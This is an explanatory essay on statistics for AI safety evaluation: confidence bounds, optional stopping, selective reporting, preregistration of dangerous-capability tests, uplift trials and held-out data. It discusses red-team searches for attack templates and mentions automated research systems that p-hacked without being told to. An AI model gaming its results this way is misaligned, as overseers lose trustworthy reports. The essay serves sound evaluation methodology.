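# Keeping statistical guarantees valid when evaluators adaptively search for failures

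## What a failure-rate guarantee says and how searching breaks it

AI evaluation means running an AI system on test inputs and judging its outputs to learn how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Safety evaluators usually want to know how often the system does something it should not, such as a chatbot helping a stranger build a weapon or a coding agent deleting files its user needed. Statistics has good methods for estimating this, some from the 1930s, and they come with guarantees. These hold on two main conditions, that the tester picks the test cases at random and that the tester fixes their number in advance.

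Evaluators of AI systems often meet neither condition. Cases cost money and failures are rare, so people look where they expect trouble, follow up what they find, stop when they are satisfied and report what seems worth reporting. Automated failure-finding programs do much the same. Both are doing adaptive search, which is any procedure in which earlier results influence which cases come next, when testing stops or what gets reported. Adaptive search can find failures much faster than random testing, but it breaks the ordinary guarantees. How badly it breaks them depends on what the evaluator meant to measure.

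### Failure rates, scorers and bounds

A failure rate is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution, as judged by a stated scorer. The distribution, such as next month's traffic to a chatbot, fixes how likely each input is. The scorer is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A stricter scorer gives a higher rate for the same system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because the same model's rate changes with the scoring rule, the sampling, the threat the evaluator has in mind and the elicitation, which is the effort spent to bring out a behaviour.

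The estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to measure. People skip defining it because a percentage seems self-explanatory. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, points out that one benchmark score can be used to estimate either how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions or how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. The second estimate is more uncertain, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

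Kaur gives a safety example from Anthropic's published account of its Claude 2 model. Out of 328 prompts, four drew a response that the scorer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt somewhere between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that applies to each response a user receives.

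A confidence bound is a limit computed from data by a method that errs in at most a stated share of repetitions. The 95% in a "95% upper bound" describes the method. If an evaluator computes many such bounds under the right conditions, at most about one in twenty will fall below the true failure rate, and she will not know which ones. A confidence interval has a limit on each side. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, also defines it by what would happen over repeated experiments.

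Hypothesis tests carry a matching guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate, the probability that a test rejects a true hypothesis. By convention, researchers often set the limit at 5%. Someone who rejects "the failure rate is 1%" whenever a valid 95% interval excludes 1% has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

### The baseline: random cases and an exact bound

To get a valid bound on the failure rate, the evaluator fixes a number of cases *n*, draws them at random and independently from the distribution of interest, runs the system on each, and has the scorer count the failures, *k*. The standard exact method for computing the bound was published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Their upper bound is the highest failure rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer failures in *n* cases is at least 5%. Higher rates are ruled out because they would make so few failures too unlikely.

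A system with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a test finds no failures, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Kaur calculates that for the 520 cases in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A run of 520 cases without a failure is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure every couple of hundred inputs.

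The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a complication. For 520 cases it gives 0.58%. Both this figure and the exact bound are one-sided, with the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit after 520 clean cases is 0.71%.

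Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wide and often cover the true failure rate more than 95% of the time, as *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) recounts, but their coverage never falls below the stated level. The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, has no such guarantee. When a system fails on none of the cases, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such intervals on simulated small evaluations of language models and found that they covered the true value much less often than they should. That paper recommends the Wilson interval, an approximate method that behaves better, or a Bayesian one. For a safety claim, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval is the natural default because the harmful error is a bound that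 is too low.

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, which has to be checked separately. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and takes *n* to be a million, although the packets share one random seed and one network layout and so amount to a single experiment. Prompt collections have a milder form of this problem, since their makers often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family correlate at only 0.1, the variance of the estimated failure rate nearly doubles, by Kaur's figures. At that correlation, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

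### Choosing where to look

Suppose a chatbot fails on 30% of the inputs in a group G, such as requests in a rare dialect, and on 0.4% of all other inputs. If G makes up 2% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.004 = 0.00992, or about 1%.

An evaluator who draws 100 cases at random will see about two from G and about one failure overall. More than a third of the time, she will see no failures and report an upper bound of 3%, which is loose but correct.

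A searcher instead sees an early case from G fail and tries more like it, so 80 of his 100 cases come from G. He finds about 24 failures. The exact 95% interval around 24% runs from about 16% to 34%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. More data would make this worse, because 1,000 cases in the same mix would narrow the interval to roughly 21% to 27%, around the same wrong rate.

The arithmetic is correct, but the searcher has estimated the failure rate on a mix of four parts G to one part everything else, and no user supplies that mix. A colleague with a weaker hunch, who took 40 cases from G, would report about 12% for the same system. It makes no difference whether the searcher is a person with a feeling for dialects or a program that concentrates its tests where it has already found failures, because the formula uses only the count.

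The error can also be an underestimate. A team that never thinks of the dialect and tests 2,000 cases from the rest of the traffic will see about eight failures and compute an upper bound of about 0.7%, below the true rate. Kaur states that without some assumption linking the test inputs to the inputs met in use, a clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. The failing region may be a tiny share of the test set but most of the traffic.

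Developers often choose hard test cases on purpose, and careful developers disclose this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a benchmark built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The card also gives 95% intervals for how often the model refuses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which attacker models had written to defeat its predecessors. Those intervals describe uncertainty about prompts of that sort. They are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they don't apply to ordinary use.

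### Choosing when to stop

Optional stopping means deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far. It is easy to overlook because it undermines a failure-rate guarantee even when every case is drawn at random.

Suppose a developer wants to state with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, but the true rate is exactly 1%. A run of 299 random cases without a failure is enough to support the statement, and this system will produce one just under 5% of the time, as the guarantee allows. If one case fails, the developer extends the run to 473 cases, the length at which a planned test could allow one failure. If a second case fails, he extends it to 628, which could allow two. Each length would keep the error rate below 5% if it were fixed in advance. But extending the run gives the system three chances to pass, so it passes about 9% of the time, even though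 nobody has falsified anything.

Someone who wants to find a failure errs in the opposite direction. If he tests random cases from the group-G system until the first failure, then reports one divided by the number of cases tried, his estimates will average 4.6% when the true rate is 1%.

Constant checking is much worse. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured its effect using results from poker games played by language-model agents. They shifted the results so that the true average advantage was zero, then simulated 2,000 evaluations of up to 5,000 hands each. A monitor computed an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the thirtieth on and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. It reported an advantage in 1,227 of the 2,000 runs, or 61%, rather than the 5% that a 95% interval would suggest. Half of these false reports came within 59 hands. A running average fluctuates,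 most of all early on, and this rule stops the evaluation when the average happens to be far enough from zero. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm.

### Choosing what to report

An evaluator tests twenty hypotheses, all of them true, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. If she then reports only a test that gave a false alarm, readers see a single result at the 5% level and can't tell that she ran nineteen others.

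The same selection distorts estimates. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time in each of twenty harm categories, and an evaluator tests each category on 100 random cases. If the evaluator reports only the category with the highest observed failure rate, that rate will be 3% or more about four times in five, purely by chance.

This can happen even when only one test is reported. Forking paths are analysis choices that would have been different if the data had been different, so one reported test stands for many possible ones. Krishnamachari gives the example of a researcher who records several metrics and, after seeing the results, makes the most flattering one the headline. Corrections for multiple tests need a count of the tests, which nobody has when choices go unrecorded.

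Much of this is ordinary good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, accepts in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators may need to adjust prompts between runs so that the model refuses less or understands the task better. It also accepts that they may need to refine scoring rubrics after seeing early outputs.

 

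The network also asks evaluators to document what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it, and how the results changed. A new rubric changes the scorer, and therefore the quantity being estimated. Documentation doesn't restore the 5% guarantee, but it lets a reader see how many versions of the evaluation were tried.

### Which claim the evaluator wants to make

Whether a search has invalidated a result depends on what the evaluator claims. Evaluators make at least four kinds of claim, and for the group-G system the answer is different for each.

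| Claim | Answer for the group-G system |
|---|---|
| Average rate in use: how often the system fails on the inputs it will meet | About 1% |
| Existence of a failing group: some group with at least a stated share of traffic fails more often than a stated limit | True for a share of 1% and a limit of 10%, because of G |
| Worst case: the highest failure rate on any single input | At least 30%, possibly 100% |
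| Success of a given attacker at a given budget | With ten independent attempts, 97% for an attacker who knows about G and 9% for one who draws from ordinary traffic |

Only the first claim needs cases that represent ordinary traffic, and an unrestricted search cannot support it by itself. Zhou and colleagues note that sampling that targets hard cases supports no conclusion about average performance. They build their method on the second claim instead, and define a failure mode as a group of inputs that exceeds a minimum share of the population and has an average score below a threshold.

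The last row of the table shows how much the attacker's success rate depends on the attacker rather than the system. OpenAI reports this kind of figure for attackers that adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model counts as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. It also matters what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the previous one, Kaur counts them as a single trial. A second trial requires restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed.

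A claim that a failure exists needs no correction for searching. If the scorer is right that the system gave a stranger working instructions for a weapon, then the system can do that, no matter how many prompts came before or how the searcher chose them. The scorer does need checking, since one that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand will produce about ten false discoveries in a search of 10,000 harmless outputs. One failing input also does not establish a failing group. To show that a group G is failing, the searcher needs random cases from within G, and he needs new ones if he drew the boundary of G around failures he had already seen. Passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that a system is robust, as Zhou and colleagues stress. The strength of a null result (an evaluation in which no failure was observed) as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a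 failure if there was one.

Researchers have five main answers to the problem. Evaluators can preregister by filing a time-stamped plan of their tests, analysis and decision rule before they see results. They can search freely, then measure what the search selected on held-out cases that the search never used. If they know how the search drew its cases, they can multiply each result by an importance weight, which is the case's probability in real traffic divided by its probability under the search. On average, this brings the searcher's 24% failure rate back to 1%. They can replace the ordinary test with an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. This lets them choose cases and stop at will. Or they can treat a complete run of the search as a single trial, repeat it independently, and report how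 often this search makes this system fail.

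## Fixing the test before looking: preregistration of dangerous-capability evaluations

Preregistration requires no new statistical methods. If evaluators follow the plan they filed, they will have chosen the number of cases, the scorer and the headline figure before seeing the results, so the ordinary confidence bound is valid for cases drawn at random.

Supporters prefer preregistration to correcting the results afterwards, when nobody can count the tests and analyses the evaluator could have chosen. A preregistered plan limits these to one, or to a short list that the evaluator can correct for. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, stress that this protection depends on the researcher committing to the plan before the data exist.

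A plan also helps outsiders who can't rerun the evaluation, since they can compare the report with the plan and see what changed. This matters most when the evaluator also sells the system. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues list ways a developer can make its own model look better, such as reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well or choosing the metric after the evaluation. They found very little in recent system cards about why developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others.

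Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the low cost of these experiments is the reason to preregister them. This responds to some economists' doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Recruiting human participants is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions of a study researchers try, whereas another prompt costs pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro seems right about the risk, but low cost also makes preregistration easier to evade. An evaluator can run the whole test, register it and run it again, and the registration will still be dated before the reported run.

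### What a plan has to fix

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would help someone cause serious harm. Its plan must specify more than a plan for an ordinary benchmark, mostly because the result depends on elicitation. Suppose a developer wants to rule out that a new model can break into small company networks largely on its own. A short plan, with invented figures, might look like this.

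| What the plan fixes | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Threat model: who might do what harm, and how | Someone with no security training sets the model to work on a small company's network |
| Tasks and estimand | Share of exercises the model can solve, in a pool of 400 separately built exercises on closed practice networks; evaluators draw 60 at random |
| Elicitation | Exact model version with safety filters off; a named agent program and set of tools; fine-tuning on a named set of solved exercises; 80 staff hours of tuning on 40 separate practice exercises; ten attempts per exercise |
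| Scorer | A program checks whether the model retrieved a hidden string; two people review every success and 20 random failures |
| Threshold | The model can solve 20% of the pool, counting an exercise as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds |
| Decision rule | Six or fewer solved: the developer treats the capability as ruled out. Seven or more: it adds safeguards before release |
| Stopping rule | Run all 60 exercises, or stop at the seventh success |
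| Exclusions | Rerun an attempt only if the practice network crashes; if the model refuses in more than 5% of attempts, the run cannot clear it |
| Permitted branch | Before the main run, switch to a newer agent program if it solves at least four more practice exercises |
| Deviations | Log each one with date and reason; an outside reviewer who has not seen the results decides whether the decision rule still applies |

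The limit of six in the decision rule comes from the exact bound described earlier. A model that can solve exactly 20% of such exercises, which is the threshold, will solve six or fewer out of 60 about 3% of the time and be wrongly cleared. Allowing seven would raise this error rate to 6.7%, above the conventional 5%. A model with a true rate of 10% is under the threshold but passes only 61% of the time, compared with 97% for a model at 5%. The team can calculate this before starting the main run and build more exercises if 61% is too low.

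Stopping at the seventh success is harmless for the decision, because no later result could change it. It does spoil the estimate of the success rate, for the same reason that stopping at the first failure did in the previous section. (Tests based on betting, which have their own section below, need no fixed number of cases at all.)

The elicitation entry is the hardest to write. If evaluators try too little, they will wrongly conclude that the system can't do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, treat this as one of the central weaknesses of such tests. Scoring refusals as failures creates a similar problem, because a refusal reflects the model's safeguards rather than its ability. The evaluator will then understate the danger if someone later gets round those safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies of people working with AI specify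 in advance the conditions of use most likely to amplify harmful capability, and vary them where possible.

### From declared assumptions to registered plans

The 2024 proposals were mostly about openness. METR, a non-profit evaluator, published an example protocol that covered an evaluation from tasks through elicitation to scoring. Barnett and Thiergart, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They name three assumptions for existing models: that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a system which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real tasks, and that the elicitation was adequate. They add seven more for forecasts about future models. They argue that development should stop if the justifications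 are inadequate.

Preregistration does not resolve these concerns. Evaluators could register the plan in the table and follow it exactly, and it would still be worthless if practice networks turned out to be harder for the model than real ones. Preregistration protects the inference from the data to the stated estimand, but Barnett and Thiergart are worried about using that estimand to draw conclusions about safety.

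McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer's published report should include the number of test items, the exact model version, the elicitation and scoring methods, and the uncertainty. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, which conditions would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer preregistered those conditions.

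STREAM differs from preregistration mainly in timing, because a developer fills it in after the results are known. The developer could choose its threshold at that point, disclose that it had not preregistered, and still satisfy the criterion. McCaslin and colleagues state that they grade the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. STREAM and preregistration work reasonably well together, since an auditor needs a full report to compare with the plan.

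PREP-Eval covers both ends. Carro and colleagues adapted it from a protocol that data-mining teams have used since the late 1990s, and divided it into six phases:

1. Goals: the team states why it is evaluating, what it will measure, what would count as success, and what resources and risks it has.
2. Design: it surveys the available methods, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis.
3. Plan: it writes a timeline and list of outputs, circulates them for comment, and lodges the preregistration, publicly or privately.
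4. Data collection: it pilots the set-up, documents any changes, runs the full test and cleans the data.
5. Analysis: it explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
6. Review: it draws conclusions, explains every deviation and files a final report beside the original plan.

Carro and colleagues let teams return to earlier phases and change the plan, as long as they explain why. This makes the protocol easier to adopt. But in the fifth phase, evaluators look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before they carry out the planned analysis. If they do adjust it, their choice of analysis depends on the data, which brings back the forking-paths problem. Readers can see that the analysis changed, which is useful, but the 5% guarantee no longer covers the new version.

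Vaccaro lists the choices that researchers can fix in advance. The list was written for experiments that use AI agents as subjects, as psychologists use people, but nearly all of it applies to safety evaluations. The choices fall into seven groups: the agent, its scaffolding (the software, tools and memory around the model), the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Some are easy to overlook. For example, a researcher can give one condition a larger token budget than another, clear or keep the agent's memory between trials, and retry failed responses only where retries help. In Vaccaro's demonstration, combining such choices produced 2,430 defensible set-ups of one experiment, which gave results in both directions.

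Vaccaro's template therefore requires exact version identifiers and word-for-word prompts for both the model under test and the model that scores its answers. Researchers who plan to check a finding on several models must name them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. This disclosure partly addresses the problem of the evaluator who ran everything on Monday, but it relies on her telling the truth. Readers who learn that a team tried fifteen prompts also can't tell from that number how far to discount the result.

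### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol to prevent p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. Researchers who use a language model to label data can do this by rewording the prompt. Under the protocol, they settle the procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the real analysis on the first eligible model to come out. They cannot have tuned the prompt to that model because it had not been released when they registered the procedure.

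To test this, they needed tasks where the truth was known and any "discovery" had to be false. In the first task, they gave models 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which were AI-written. None were, so they counted a hack whenever a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, they took 100 pairs of consecutive days from people's food diaries and asked which day had fewer calories. No one had changed these people's diets, so the second day should be lower about half the time, and they set the threshold for a hack at 53%. They ran both tasks with 11 configurations. Some used plain prompts, and some used slanted ones, such as describing a diet intervention as promising. Others changed the randomness of the output or put ten items into one prompt. They tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, six of them released after the team registered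 its own experiment in March 2026.

In the review task, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a false effect, and 17 of those configurations (73.9%, 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%) failed to produce it on the next model. In the diary task, 32 of 44 failed (72.7%, 95% interval 58.2% to 83.7%). In the preregistered part of the experiment, seven configurations had produced the false effect on the last model before registration, and six of them (86%) failed to on the first model after it. With so few cases, a 95% interval around that 86% would run from about 49% to 97%.

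A baseline for these percentages can be calculated from the published results. In the diary task, 24% of all usable combinations crossed the 53% line, and configurations that had just crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next 27% of the time. Choosing a configuration because it had worked therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next model, which is about the best result the protocol could be expected to produce. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the slant carried over.

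In the diary task, the 53% threshold is easy to reach by chance with only 100 items. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 hacks may therefore have been luck, and a fresh set of diaries might have exposed them just as well without a new model.

The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, tests on the next model detected the effect about as often as repeat tests on the same model. Someone registering on a random date in the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model. But both tasks require a choice between two labels, which is very different from an agent working through a network.

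A developer could apply this protocol to dangerous capabilities by freezing its evaluation on the current model and registering it for the next one. The protocol filters out false findings because prompts tuned to one model often fail on another. But prompts tuned to elicit a dangerous capability may fail on the new model for the same reason, making that model look safer than it is. The developer can therefore freeze the tasks, scorer and threshold in advance, but needs to be able to adapt the elicitation to the new model.

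### Trials that registered their plans

The best examples of preregistration in this field are trials of human uplift, the increase in what people can do with access to an AI system. Early trials were small. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and a 2025 laboratory study with eight participants and no reported statistical method.

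Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models, whose safety classifiers were off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team registered the trial before participants began. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

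Four of the 77 people with language models managed this (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The plan had assumed 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference. Given five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Registration stopped anyone from switching to an outcome with more successes, but it couldn't make up for the plan's overestimated success rates.

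The trial also departed from its plan several times, and its report says where:

- The registered test was a z-test, an approximation that fails when successes are rare. The team replaced it with Fisher's exact test in a fuller analysis plan, which it registered after the trial had started.
- After the trial ended, the team cut the amount of virus that counted as success in one task to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little starting material to reach it.
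- On the second day, it added an easier standard for the pipetting task so that people could move on.
- It lowered the yield needed for an intermediate step in another task before anyone had submitted a sample.

The team made the first two changes when it could already know that successes were scarce, but the analysts stayed blind to who was in which group until both changes were final. If access to language models makes no difference, random assignment makes the group labels unrelated to anything the analysts had seen, so they could not have steered the comparison, and Fisher's test keeps its 5% limit on false positives. The estimand did change, because "success" now meant something easier. An evaluator who tests a single model has no group labels to hide, so she can't make late changes this safely.

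In the cell culture task, 68.8% of all randomised participants succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly all sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). A team with no plan could have led with the second comparison. Because there was a plan, readers can see that this comparison was a supporting analysis of a secondary outcome, one of several tested without correction for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues still write in their discussion that access improved cell culture performance, which is a stronger claim than their main analysis of that task supports. They had also chosen a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies improvement.

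*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models and reached a very different headline result. It gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study also tested the models alone, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends, and they often did better than the novices who used them. During the study, the team added a newly released model and stopped one benchmark early after participants found its questions online. Both changes were reasonable, and a plan can provide for such events. But no plan could reconcile the two studies, because they measured different things. Someone worried about biological weapons has to decide whether answering questions or handling cells is the better guide to the risk.

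Results also go out of date. RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The uplift was not statistically significant. By June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A null result from a careful trial applies to the models tested, and these had been superseded within months.

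### Who requires a plan

Carro and colleagues report that most jurisdictions require sponsors of clinical trials to register their methods and analysis plans and get a regulator's approval beforehand. AI developers face looser requirements. According to the same account, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks, with designs that draw on independent information. That requirement concerns the quality of the evaluation, and a developer can run a good evaluation without committing to it in advance. The UK institute says it uses preregistration in its own work.

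Company safety frameworks come closer to preregistration because they announce a threshold in advance. Barnett and Thiergart describe the early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as tying a response, such as withholding a model, to success on test tasks. This is useful, but if a framework names only a capability, evaluators can still choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the scorer after seeing the first results, and those choices can decide which side of the threshold a model lands on.

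### Where fixed plans run into trouble

The most common complaint about a preregistered plan is that it makes people miss surprises. Vaccaro and Carro and colleagues both reply that evaluators can explore as much as they like, provided they label it as exploration and then confirm what they found in a registered test. This reply is even stronger for dangerous capabilities than they suggest, because proof that a model can do something needs no correction for searching. Evaluators need the plan when they want to say how often the model does it, or that it can't.

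A better objection is that preregistration takes time. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators working to aggressive commercial schedules, and Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol may be counterproductive when the timeline is very short. A developer can write most of the plan before the model is finished, but writing it still takes someone's time.

Elicitation methods also keep improving, and a team should be able to adopt a better one after registering its plan. Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which researchers register each branch and the condition for taking it. In one example, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. The cyber plan above has such a branch for a better agent program.

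If the better program turns up after the model has passed the main run, the team can draw 60 fresh exercises, run them with the new program and require the model to pass both runs. This needs no correction, because a model that reaches the 20% threshold with either program has at most about a 3% chance of passing the run with that program, and so at most about a 3% chance of passing both. The extra run does raise the chance of adding unnecessary safeguards. If a developer instead reruns a test that the model failed and keeps the pass, a model at the threshold has about a 6% chance of being cleared in two independent tries, and that chance grows with every further try. A plan can therefore freely allow extra runs that look for the capability while strictly limiting reruns meant to clear the model.

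Publishing a plan might also reveal hazards, since a detailed threat model for a biological evaluation could help people who want to cause harm. Carro and colleagues allow developers to register plans privately and share them only with trusted outsiders. For reports, McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short fingerprint that anyone can later check against the document.

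A developer could still deposit twenty sealed plans and later open only the one that gave a favorable result. Thomas and colleagues raise this problem for preregistration in general and note that registries already guard against it. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. Whoever holds sealed safety plans would at least have to publish how many were deposited for each model.

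Finally, people may ignore their plans. Medicine has long faced this incentive. Carro and colleagues describe how drug developers often buried or played down evidence that drugs had side effects or didn't work, and the remedy included regulators to approve trial plans as well as a registry to store them. An auditor of AI evaluations would need to check whether the report includes every registered outcome, whether every reported outcome was registered, and what the team knew when it made each change. An auditor couldn't make these comparisons for a system card with no plan behind it, but the trial by Hong and colleagues is easy to audit because the team published its plans and code.

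### What would show that it works

The existing evidence comes mostly from psychology, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as Vaccaro notes. This could be because plans prevent false findings or because careful researchers are the ones who register.

A direct test of preregistration would randomly require half the evaluation teams to register a plan. All the teams would have a reason to want a particular answer, and they would evaluate systems built to have known success rates on a pool of tasks, some above the danger threshold and some below. If preregistration works, the registered teams should clear dangerous systems no more often than their stated error rate allows, and should still clear most of the safe ones. The experiment would need about 75 evaluations of dangerous systems in each half to have the usual 80% chance of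 detecting a drop in wrong clearances from 20% to 5%. This would be expensive with human teams but cheap with AI agents. AI agents would also be realistic subjects, since Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which automated research systems p-hacked without being told to.

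## Searching on some cases and measuring on others

Data splitting restores much of the freedom that a preregistered plan removes. Evaluators set some cases aside, search on the rest however they like, freeze whatever they find, and measure it on the cases they set aside. They can change course, stop at any point, and keep no record of what they tried, because the guarantee depends only on the final measurement. Preregistering that measurement helps outsiders trust it.

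### Why fresh cases give a valid interval

An attack template is text wrapped around a harmful request to get a model to answer it. Suppose an evaluator's search settles on one. She freezes it, along with the model version, settings and scorer, and tries it on 400 randomly drawn held-out requests. The search never used these requests, so it cannot have fitted the template to them. The number of successes therefore varies as it would for a template chosen before any testing, and the exact interval is valid for this template's success rate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the same reason for testing machine-learning predictors on held-out data: the predictor is independent of the data used to test it.

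The cases used in the search lack this independence, because choosing the template that performed best on them favors templates that got lucky. Suppose the evaluator tries 50 templates on 100 requests each, the results are independent, and every template has a true success rate of 5%. An average template will succeed about five times, but the best of the 50 will typically succeed about ten times. In 44% of such searches, the exact 95% interval for the best template's success rate will lie entirely above 5%. Its expected success rate on fresh requests is still 5%. If it succeeds on 20 of the 400 held-out requests, the interval runs from about 3% to 8%.

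Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. For *H* equally good candidates, each tried on *n* cases, it is roughly *s*√(2 ln *H* / *n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of a single result. The formula gives 6 points for the 50 templates, and the exact average is 5.5. If some templates really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real and remains on fresh cases.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an automated search for better prompts for language models that check AI-written clinical notes. The search gained five to seven percentage points on the 20 consultations used to decide whether to accept a new prompt, but the gain disappeared on 47 held-out consultations. In the first campaign, the researchers had already saved the winning prompt when they discovered this, and it later produced 21.9% false alarms on new data. In later work,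 they measured the old prompts on the held-out consultations before searching, used those consultations once more at the end, and accepted a new prompt only if it did better there. No new prompt did. Forty-seven consultations are too few to rule out a small real gain, but the rule kept the team from adopting a change based on eight wins against three losses, a split that chance easily produces (p = 0.23).

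Held-out cases support claims only about the distribution they came from. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a safety patch for fine-tuned open-weight models. The researchers fitted the patch on about 60% of each benchmark's prompts and scored it on the other 40%. They note that this measures generalisation within those benchmarks, not transfer to prompts outside them. The split should also keep near-identical prompts together, or the search will have used close copies of the held-out cases.

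### Choosing the safest or the most dangerous

The winner's curse is most harmful when a developer is searching for the safest option. Suppose a developer tries 50 system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and the true failure rate is 5% with every one of them. If each prompt is tested on 100 requests, the safest-looking one will typically show a single failure, and in about a quarter of such searches at least one prompt will show none. The exact 95% upper bound on the selected prompt's failure rate will fall below the true 5% in 85% of searches, when it should do so in at most 5%. Testing the selected prompt on a fresh set of requests restores the guarantee.

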